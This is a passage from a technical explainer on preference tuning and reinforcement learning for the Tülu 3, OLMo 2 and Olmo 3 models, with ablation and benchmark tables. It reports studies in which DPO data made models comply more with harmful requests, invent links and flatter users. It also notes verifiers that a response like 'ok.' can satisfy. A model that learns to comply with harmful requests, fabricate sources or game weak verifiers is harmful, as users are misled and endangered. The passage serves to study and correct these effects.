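| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
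| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that length-normalized DPO works best because it was the only algorithm that beat the SFT checkpoint. But they tried it in six runs and standard DPO in only one. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, standard DPO scored 55.2 and the normalized form scored between 46.8 and 55.7. The best-scoring run was the only DPO run of either kind that stopped after one epoch, so the benefit may have come from shorter training rather than from normalization.

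The normalized runs suggest that too much training was the main problem. With three epochs at the higher learning rate, the score rose steadily with β and matched the SFT checkpoint's at β = 15. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change in the policy, so the runs with larger β probably scored higher because their policies changed less. With β fixed at 5, cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised the score from 53.4 to 56.1, and training for one epoch instead of three raised it to 57.3.

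The team returned to PPO later in development. They trained a reward model on one of their own preference mixes and ran PPO on the same prompts, trying several β values and warm-up settings. PPO's average score stayed slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (multi-GPU servers), while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much compute.

This comparison doesn't establish that DPO is the better algorithm. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and think more tuning or compute could improve PPO's results. The stronger argument for DPO is that it takes less compute. Testing a new preference mix with PPO means training another reward model and running reinforcement learning again, and the team tested many mixes. They kept PPO mainly for RLVR.

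### Settings and memory

The final 8B and 70B runs used length-normalized DPO with β = 5 for one epoch, in batches of 128 pairs with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The learning rate rose over the first 10% of training and then fell linearly. The 8B model received about 2,100 updates, compared with 14,700 in SFT. DPO took 10 hours on 8 GPUs (80 GPU-hours) for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs (about 1,200 GPU-hours) for the 70B model, less than half the compute of SFT in each case.

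The learning rate varied most from model to model:

| Model | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Tülu 3's DPO learning rates are a tenth of its SFT rates. The DPO rate for OLMo 2 32B is half its SFT rate and ten times the DPO rate for Tülu 3 70B. For OLMo 2 7B, the team chose the highest of the five DPO rates it tried, so a higher one might have worked better. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team tuned the learning rate together with the number of pairs.

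Standard DPO code keeps both the policy and the reference model in GPU memory. For a 70B model at 16 bits per parameter, the reference model's weights alone take about 140 GB. But the reference model never changes and the responses are fixed, so its log-probabilities are constant. The Tülu 3 team computed them once with the initial model, stored them, and trained without the reference model in memory.

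They saved more memory by processing the chosen and rejected responses separately, instead of joining them into one batch of twice the size as standard code does. In a test on Llama 3.1, the two changes reduced memory use and left the training loss nearly unchanged.

### Scores before and after DPO

The published checkpoints make it possible to compare each model just before and just after DPO. These are the Tülu 3 results:

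| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 | 72.6 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 | 55.7 → 67.9 | – |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

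(The 8B average of 60.6 after SFT is half a point higher than the figure in the SFT ablations.)

DPO's largest gain at every model size is on AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark scored by an LLM judge. At 8B, the average over all twelve benchmarks rose by 4.1 points, or 2.6 without AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4o labeled the preference pairs, so some of the improvement may come from learning a style that LLM judges rate highly.

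The effect on math and code is less consistent. MATH rose by 10.5 points at 8B but fell by 3.5 at 405B. HumanEval fell at 8B and 70B but rose at 405B. Safety scores fell at all three sizes.

The same comparison for the Olmo models shows whether these changes depend on the data and base model:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.4 → 9.5 | 13.2 → 14.1 | 93.2 → 89.9 |
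| OLMo 2 7B | 10.2 → 27.9 | 25.3 → 30.3 | 94.6 → 93.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 11.5 → 38.3 | 29.5 → 35.2 | 94.3 → 90.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 16.9 → 44.1 | 35.9 → 46.8 | 93.8 → 91.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 | 94.4 → 92.4 | 65.8 → 67.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1 → 78.6 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 64.8 → 65.3 |

AlpacaEval scores improved for every model, including Olmo 3 Think, whose preference pairs involved no judge. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from GPT-4o's preferences.

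Safety scores fell after DPO in all seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, by 0.9 to 5.9 points, and rose slightly in both Olmo 3 Think models. Olmo 3 uses a different evaluation suite, so score levels aren't comparable across generations, though the direction of each model's change is.

The rating method is a plausible cause in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. GPT-4o rated responses on four aspects, none of which directly rewards refusing a harmful request. If one model refuses such a request and another complies, the compliant answer can get the higher mean score and become the chosen response.

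### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found pairs of this kind in OLMo 2's preference data and tested what happens without them. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused nearly all the harmful requests they tried. Afterwards, it refused most requests that came alone, but complied about 7% of the time when a harmless formatting instruction followed the request. Safety tests can easily miss this weakness because they usually present harmful requests without extra instructions.

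To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used the activations of the SFT checkpoint, the vectors it computes internally as it processes text:

1. For a prompt that the SFT and DPO checkpoints answer differently, run both answers through the SFT checkpoint and average the activations over each answer's tokens. Subtracting the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's gives a direction that represents the change in behavior.
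2. For every preference pair, do the same with the chosen and rejected responses.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely their directions match the direction of the behavior.

The method can also reveal behaviors that nobody was looking for. The researchers used these similarities to cluster a random sample of user prompts and preference pairs. One cluster involved bold headings, and another involved longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests and pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

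They then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint after changing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the 378,341 in the dataset. Deleting those pairs lowered the rate of harmful responses by about 62%, to 2.9%. Swapping their chosen and rejected labels instead lowered it by 78%, to 1.7%. Each rate comes from 100 responses to each of 120 prompts, with GPT-5-mini deciding which responses were harmful.

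Deleting the pairs is a better test of cause than swapping their labels, because swapping adds as many as 30,000 pairs that may favor refusal, which could reduce compliance even if the original pairs hadn't caused it. The 2.9% that remains after deletion suggests that lower-ranked pairs also contribute.

Ranking the whole dataset took 12 GPU-hours, or about $30. A gradient-based method cost $320 and an LLM judge $500, and removing the pairs they ranked highest reduced the behavior less. The LLM judge was best in Rosser and Lee's SFT experiment with planted financial advice, so the best method probably depends on the behavior. Both studies found that filtering can change how often a model refuses.

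The main limitation is that Xiao and Aranguri tested interventions on only one behavior, because each test required a full DPO run. That behavior also appears in OLMo 2 32B, but they retrained only the 7B model. Their experiments show that a particular set of preference pairs can cause an unwanted behavior, but other unwanted behaviors may not come from such a set.

### Weakened refusals and invented links in Dolci

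Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to predict side effects before training. They start from the exponential tilt, which implies that if a reward is the sum of several parts, each part multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. If β is 0.5 and responses with links happen to earn one extra point, each of them becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to responses without links, whether or not the links work.

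The team looked for such parts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. It ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model and used statistical tests to find the features that differed between the two sets. DPO may strengthen the features that are more common in the chosen responses.

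Once the team has identified an unwanted trait, it can intervene in four ways:

- Data filtering removes or downweights the examples or tokens that carry the trait.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the trait. The instruction then explains why the trait appears, so the model has less reason to show it when the instruction is gone.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations toward the trait during training, with a similar effect.
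- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.

As a check, the team planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts and made new pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait only in the chosen response. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its responses, according to Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*. The interventions substantially reduced the planted traits, though filtering tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits.

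Traits that nobody planted were harder to remove. The Goodfire team mostly trained models ranging in size from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B on the roughly 260,000 Dolci preference pairs made for Olmo 3 Instruct. DPO improved general performance but made the models more likely to comply with some harmful requests, especially those framed as fiction. The team traced part of this increase to pairs in which the chosen response accepted the framing and the rejected one refused. They report that training on the corrected data gave a similar performance gain without the loss of safety.

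DPO also made the models produce many more links, particularly in answers to sensitive questions. The team checked the links by hand and found that almost all were invented. The interventions reduced the problem, but not to its level before DPO. The team also couldn't fully remove the models' tendency to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, which a general test of flattery had missed.

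One unexpected cluster of preference pairs contained requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals. After DPO, the model complied with these requests.

Goodfire says its predictions match what models learn with an R² of 0.9, meaning they account for 90% of the variation in the measured changes. That is a high overall fit, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will predict any particular harmful behavior. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since it is building these methods into its product Silico, and the announcement invites readers to sign up.

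In its own account of the work, published on 9 September 2026, Ai2 (2026) accepted that preference training on its data increased compliance with harmful requests. Dataset makers don't usually publicize such problems. But Ai2 relayed Goodfire's experiments without replicating them, and it also used the account to promote the value of its open releases. Aranguri, who worked with Xiao on the OLMo 2 study, also co-wrote the Goodfire study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

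### Changes in values across Olmo 3's stages

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* provides more independent evidence, using Ai2's own checkpoints and a different test. It evaluates five stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct: the base model, SFT on the Think data, SFT on the Instruct data, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each of the 43,960 questions involves an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. An LLM judge rates how strongly each answer favors either value, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the ratings into a ranking of the values.

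Safety-related values rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least, perhaps because its rewards came from checking answers rather than from preferences.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels also tried to predict the changes over DPO from the preference data alone. For each pair, they subtracted the activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen one, as Xiao and Aranguri had done, and measured how far the difference pointed toward each value. They report a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order.

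Sun and colleagues attribute most of the change in these hundreds of values to a single cause, the model refusing less often. In the original test, the answers that best express some values are nearly always refusals, so those values rise and fall together. The researchers therefore made a second test whose questions don't call for refusals, and changes in values were still related to refusal, though less strongly.

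The researchers also trained the SFT model on about 16,000 sampled preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with chosen and rejected swapped. The swapped labels raised the values associated with refusal, and the changes were larger and easier to predict than with the original labels. Both runs used the same responses, so the SFT model seems easier to push further toward refusal than away from it.

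The prediction method failed on HH-Harmless, a preference dataset about harmful requests. The dataset's chosen responses are safer than its rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make the model safer. DPO made the model less safe despite this gap, which delta learning relies on, apparently because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written by itself.

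## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

SFT and DPO train on responses that exist before training begins, while RLVR trains on responses that the model writes along the way. Lambert and colleagues, who named the method, gave it the same KL-penalized objective as DPO, with a verifier v in place of the learned reward:

maximize the average of v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

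v(x, y) = 10 if the response is correct, 0 if it isn't

The reference model is the DPO checkpoint. For Tülu 3 8B, β was 0.05, a weak penalty next to a reward of 10. Under the best policy, the odds of a correct response are e^(10/0.05), or e²⁰⁰, times the odds under the DPO checkpoint. Even if the checkpoint solved a problem only 1% of the time, the best policy would solve it practically every time.

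So the penalty hardly limits how often the ideal policy is right, but it does affect which correct responses it gives. Correct responses all earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, and a solution that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Real training runs stop long before they reach the ideal policy, and they can change the model's style or its other skills.

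### The three verifiers

The Tülu 3 team used 29,946 prompts of three kinds:

| Prompts | Number | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | Takes the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | Looks for the final answer in several possible formats and compares it with the known answer |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | Runs a check written for that type of constraint |

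For a constraint prompt such as "Describe a lighthouse using only lowercase letters", the verifier looks for capital letters. It doesn't check whether the response describes a lighthouse, so "ok." would earn the full reward of 10.

The math verifiers have a similar weakness because they don't check the reasoning. A response with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound solution. The verifiers can also reject a correct answer. If the answer to a GSM8K problem is 21 and the response ends "There are 21 rolls left, enough for 3 more customers", the response gets no reward because the verifier uses the last number, 3.

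All three training sets closely resemble the benchmarks used to evaluate the model. Two are the training splits of benchmarks in the evaluation suite, and the third uses IFEval's constraints. The GSM8K prompts also include the eight worked examples that precede each question in the evaluation. Higher scores on these benchmarks therefore show that the training worked as intended, but they are weak evidence of better math or instruction following in general.

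### One math problem through PPO

Suppose the problem is "A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 75 rolls. How many are left?" Training on it with PPO involves five steps:

1. The policy writes a response of up to 2,048 tokens, sampling each token from its own probabilities. The trainer stores those probabilities.
2. The verifier extracts the last number and compares it with 21. The reward, 10 or 0, goes to the final token.
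3. Each token also receives a small cost, β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. Together, these costs estimate the KL penalty.
4. A second network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The trainer uses these estimates to calculate the token's advantage, which measures how much better the response turned out than expected from that point.
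5. The trainer makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward alone doesn't indicate which part of a response was good or bad, so the advantage relies on changes in the value model's estimate. If V_t is the estimate before token t and r_t is the token's reward, then

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + 0.95 · δ_{t+1} + 0.95² · δ_{t+2} + …

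In the table below, each reasoning step counts as one token, the value estimates are invented, and the KL penalty is left out. Both responses begin with the same correct multiplication, but the second then gets the subtraction wrong.

| Step | Estimate before the step | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | 6 | +2 | +3.9 |
| 96 − 75 = 21 | 8 | +1 | +2.0 |
| The answer is 21 (reward 10) | 9 | +1 | +1.0 |
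| 12 × 8 = 96 | 6 | +2 | −5.5 |
| 96 − 75 = 31 | 8 | −5 | −7.9 |
| The answer is 31 (reward 0) | 3 | −3 | −3.0 |

The wrong subtraction has the most negative advantage because the value model's estimate drops there. The correct multiplication before it also gets a negative advantage in this response, but a positive one in the other response. Over many samples, these penalties on correct steps partly cancel out.

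The factor of 0.95 makes the value model important in long responses. A token 100 positions before the end receives only 0.6% of the final δ directly. Almost all of its training signal comes from changes in the value model's estimates at positions closer to it, which are useful only if those estimates are good.

For the update itself, PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response:

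ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

L = −min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) · A_t)

The clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage, raising its probability past 60% no longer lowers the loss, and the same is true of reducing it below 40% when the advantage is negative. The trainer goes over each batch of responses four times before discarding it, so without clipping, repeated updates on the same lucky guess could change the policy a lot.

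Clipping limits how far one batch of training can move the policy from the version that generated the batch, while the KL penalty applies to the policy's total change since the DPO checkpoint.

The value model trains at the same time, by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the returns that the responses earned.

### What the Tülu 3 team learned about the setup

The team initialized the value model from a general reward model trained on the 8B preference mix. This gave better GSM8K and average scores than initializing it from the DPO checkpoint, probably because a reward model already produces a score for text and so needs less training before its estimates become useful.

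The team also tried adding the same reward model's score to the verifier's reward, but found that the verifier's reward worked better by itself and that the combined reward made the evaluation scores noisier. The published commands in Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* set the multiplier for the reward model's score to zero, so the reward model influences training only through the value model's initial weights.

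The team also compared RLVR runs started from the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Both reached the same reward on the training prompts, but the run from SFT moved further from its reference model and usually had worse test scores. Training reward alone therefore isn't enough to choose between two setups.

The team also varied β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. With a smaller β, the policy moved further from the DPO checkpoint, and average scores across the evaluation suite tended to fall as the KL divergence grew. The verifiers check only the final answer or the constraint, so a policy can lose other skills without losing any reward. In principle, a larger β prevents this, but it also slows learning on the target tasks.

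Some of the less prominent implementation details matter too:

- **Unfinished responses.** A response that reaches 2,048 tokens without an end-of-text token gets a score of −10. Without this penalty, a wrong answer and an endless one would both score 0, and the model would have no reason to finish a solution it was getting wrong.
- **Dropout.** Many training setups randomly switch off parts of the network to reduce overfitting. The team disabled this because it changes the token probabilities from one pass to the next. If a token had a probability of 50% during sampling and 65% during the update purely because of dropout, the ratio would be 1.3, and PPO would clip it even though the weights hadn't changed.
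- **Repeated prompts.** The trainer goes through the prompts several times in a new random order, and the policy writes a new response each time.

Sampling is slow because the model generates long responses token by token. The team therefore ran sampling on separate GPUs while other GPUs trained the model. In the published 8B command, seven GPUs train and one generates responses. For the 70B model, 40 train and four generate. But because this arrangement is asynchronous, responses come from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being updated. The ratio ρ_t corrects for some of this difference if the generating copy isn't too far behind.

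The team saved a checkpoint every 40 to 100 steps and chose the one with the best scores on the development benchmarks, so the final model may not be the last one in the run. This let them stop before the average score declined, but, like keeping the best of several SFT runs, it may make the published gains slightly too high.

### The conflicting settings for the 70B model

The Tülu 3 paper gives two KL coefficients for the 70B run, 0.07 in a table caption and 0.7 in the text. Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B* model card and the published command both list 0.07, so 0.7 is almost certainly a misprint.

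The sources give different lengths for the run. The paper and the command both specify 400,000 episodes, where an episode is one sampled response, but the model card lists 100,000. At 640 responses per batch, the run would take 625 batches at the higher figure and about 156 at the lower. The lower figure might describe the checkpoint the team selected, or it might have been copied by mistake from another model's settings.

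### From DPO to RLVR in Tülu 3

RLVR changed the scores much less than DPO had:

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 → 34.5 | 49.6 → 49.8 | 49.8 → 51.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 → 55.0 | 67.9 → 67.6 | – |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
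| Average | 64.7 → 65.1 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

(The 70B averages come from the model card and are slightly lower than the paper's. The card's 8B averages are also lower, at 64.4 and 64.8, but the gain is the same.)

At 8B, the whole improvement comes from the three target benchmarks. Their gains add up to 6.3 points, while the other nine scores fall by a total of 1.6 points, mostly on safety and TruthfulQA. The GSM8K gain is the most convincing, at about 44 more correct answers out of 1,319 problems. The IFEval gain is only about seven prompts out of 541 and could easily be due to chance.

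The 70B model gained almost nothing. It already solved 93.5% of GSM8K, and on problems that a model nearly always solves, the value model learns to predict the full reward. The advantages are then close to zero, which leaves little training signal. This can't be the full explanation, since the model improved by only 0.7 points on MATH, where it still failed more than a third of the problems.

The 405B run used only the MATH prompts. According to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, this worked better for larger models than the GSM8K and constraint data, while smaller models benefited from more variety. Ai2 suggests that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialized data. Another possibility is that most GSM8K problems were too easy for the 405B model to learn from.

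This run raised the MATH score by 7.4 points, but 3.5 of those points made up for the loss during DPO, so the final model is only 3.9 points above its SFT checkpoint. Scores on GSM8K and IFEval also rose by about a point each, although neither was part of the run.

The 405B run lasted only about 75 steps. Each step took around 550 seconds to generate responses, 25 to copy the new weights to the generating GPUs and 1,500 to train. If these happened one after another, the run took about 43 hours. To save compute, the team used an 8B value model for a policy 50 times its size. The 70B run also took its value model from the 8B reward model. Nobody has published a comparison with larger value models for these runs, so it's unclear how much the small one limited the results.

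### OLMo 2's successive runs

For OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Walsh and colleagues used the same three kinds of prompt. The 7B model needed one RLVR run, and the 13B model needed three.

The first 13B run used all three kinds of prompt, and the resulting model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. The team then trained the resulting checkpoint on the GSM8K training set alone, which raised the GSM8K score. A third run, on the MATH training set alone, raised both scores. The final model's card, Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct*, confirms this sequence. It lists the second run's checkpoint as the starting point and the MATH prompts as the data.

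Besides changing the data, the team chose β separately for each run (0.1, 0.03 and 0.1) and restarted the value model from the reward model each time. If each run also used its own starting checkpoint as the reference, the KL penalty was reset twice, and the policy could move further from the DPO checkpoint than in a single run. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the narrower data, the restarts or the extra training raised the scores.

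Ai2 also had to retrain the first OLMo 2 models because it found, after releasing them, that post-training had used different rules from pretraining for splitting text before tokenization. In January 2025, it released the corrected models under the original names and kept the old ones with "preview" added to their names.

Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 1B and 32B models with GRPO, which needs no value model. The 32B run sampled 16 responses per prompt, with β set to 0.1. Ai2 later switched to GRPO for Tülu 3 as well, training Tülu 3.1 8B with it, according to *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the guide to Ai2's training code.

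These are the scores before and after RLVR, including all three runs for the 13B model:

| Model | Algorithm | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | GRPO | 59.0 → 68.3 | 14.1 → 20.7 | 67.1 → 70.1 | 89.9 → 87.6 | 40.6 → 42.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | PPO | 82.6 → 85.1 | 30.3 → 32.5 | 73.0 → 72.3 | 93.7 → 93.3 | 55.9 → 56.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | PPO | 82.3 → 87.4 | 35.2 → 39.2 | 80.2 → 82.6 | 90.3 → 89.7 | 62.0 → 63.4 |
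| OLMo 2 32B | GRPO | 85.7 → 87.6 | 46.8 → 49.7 | 83.8 → 85.6 | 91.9 → 85.9 | 68.8 → 68.8 |

Math improved at every size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 1B model gained the most, perhaps because it had the most room to improve. We can't tell from the table whether GRPO is better than PPO, because no model size was trained with both.

At 32B, the average stayed the same because a six-point drop in safety canceled the gains elsewhere. Without the safety score, the average would have risen 0.7 points. Safety also fell at the other three sizes, as it did for Tülu 3 8B and 70B. None of the RLVR prompts is designed to reward refusing a harmful request, so only the KL penalty helps preserve that behavior. Adding harmful requests with a suitable verifier would test this explanation, but refusals are harder for a program to check than numbers.

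### Does RLVR add ability?

After RLVR, Tülu 3 8B answers 44 more GSM8K problems correctly than the DPO checkpoint. The DPO checkpoint may never have been able to solve these problems, or it may have solved them in some attempts but not in the one that was scored. In the second case, RLVR makes the model more reliable without extending what it can do.

Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first. Training has made the model better in ordinary use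 but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compares base models with versions trained by RLVR on math, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

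Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Wrong reasoning can still produce the right number, and hundreds of attempts allow many such guesses, but Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of those problems.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) responds differently, arguing that most RLVR runs are too short and use too few kinds of task. The team trained a 1.5B reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, occasionally replacing the reference model with a recent checkpoint. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weak. On some math tasks where it was already strong, pass@k with many attempts stayed flat or fell.

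These findings are compatible. The exponential tilt can make a very rare solution common, but in practice the trainer can only reinforce solutions that the policy samples. Over 400,000 episodes, the Tülu 3 70B run samples each prompt about 13 times. If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has a 75% chance of at least one success in 13. If it solves the problem in 1% of attempts, the chance is 12%. Skills learned on one problem can improve these odds on others as training continues, and a longer run gives more time for this to happen.

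The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 runs were short and narrow compared with those in *ProRL*, so most of their gains probably come from greater reliability. The published GSM8K and MATH scores don't show whether this is true because they are based on only one attempt per problem. Anyone with enough compute could check, since the checkpoints from before and after RLVR are public.

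## Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

Tülu 3's reinforcement learning covered math problems and checkable constraints, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Olmo 3 Think adds code and general chat, and allows 32,768 tokens because each response includes its reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues' setup, OlmoRL, combines a modified version of GRPO with new software for generating responses, the step that takes up most of each run.

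### How GRPO sets advantages

PPO needs a value model to estimate how much reward to expect. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this model is typically as large as the policy. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMath (2024), doesn't use a value model. Instead, the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average reward as the expected reward.

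Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a math problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the advantage is +0.75 for a correct solution and −0.25 for a wrong one. Basic GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.433 here:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | If correct, after division | If wrong, after division |
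|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| None or all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. This happens often with hard problems. A policy with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 66% of the time.

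GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. When a solution starts well and then goes wrong, it penalizes the good steps as much as the mistake, whereas a value model could assign them different advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often use far more responses per prompt than PPO runs, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing responses within the group. The Olmo 3 runs use groups of eight.

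### What OlmoRL changes

For a group of G responses, OlmoRL maximizes

J = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ min(wᵢₜ, c) · min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · Aᵢ)

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here i indexes the responses, t indexes the tokens in each response, rᵢ is the reward and N is the total number of tokens. As in PPO, ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The factor w corrects for differences between two pieces of software, and c is its upper limit.

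Most of the changes come from earlier methods, mainly DAPO and Dr. GRPO. OlmoRL doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, because that gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. In the table above, division multiplies the advantages by 2 when half the responses are correct and by 3 when only one is. The distortion can be much larger with scores from an LLM judge. If four responses score 0.7 and four score 0.8, the advantages are only ±0.05, but division turns them into ±1, as if half the responses were completely wrong. However, *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, argues that dividing keeps the gradient reliable when rewards are rare.

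Another change gives every token in a group equal weight. The form of GRPO in *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) first averages the loss within each response. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. OlmoRL instead divides the loss by the total number of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues describe this as the total for the whole batch, but their formula uses the total for one group, which still gives tokens less weight in groups with long responses.

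OlmoRL also discards groups in which all rewards are equal. Without replacements, the batches would shrink as the policy improves and solves more prompts on every attempt. DAPO avoids this by generating responses to three times as many prompts as it needs. OlmoRL uses active sampling, which keeps generating until the batch is full of groups with unequal rewards. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a similar method that collects responses with nonzero advantages and updates the policy only when there are enough. Ettinger and colleagues call their version novel, but it is new mainly in how efficiently it does this while training continues.

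Olmo 3 uses asymmetric clipping, with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.272, which allows larger probability increases for tokens in successful responses. If a token had a probability of 10%, an update can raise it to 12.72% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, compared with 12% under the usual symmetric limit.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty. Basic GRPO adds this penalty to the loss, whereas PPO in Tülu 3 subtracts it from the reward. Ettinger and colleagues removed it so that the policy could move further from its starting point. They report that this caused neither instability nor over-optimization, in which a model raises its reward at the expense of other abilities. In Tülu 3, by contrast, average scores tended to fall as the policy moved away from its starting point. Olmo 3's wider range of tasks may make the penalty less necessary.

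The factor w corrects for a mismatch between vLLM, which generates the responses, and the program that trains the model. The two can compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. If vLLM gives a token a probability of 20% and the trainer gives it 30%, w is 1.5, which compensates for vLLM sampling the token too rarely. Capping w at 2 prevents a few large mismatches from dominating an update. The published settings include this correction for Olmo 3 Think 32B and RL-Zero, but not for the 7B Think and Instruct models.

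The results support OlmoRL as a whole but give little evidence about which of its changes matter. The team compared runs with and without active sampling, and found that it kept batches full and made the training loss much less variable. They published no such comparison for the other changes, because the runs were too long and expensive to test every choice. They mostly tested new algorithms on math alone.

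### Prompts and rewards in Dolci RL

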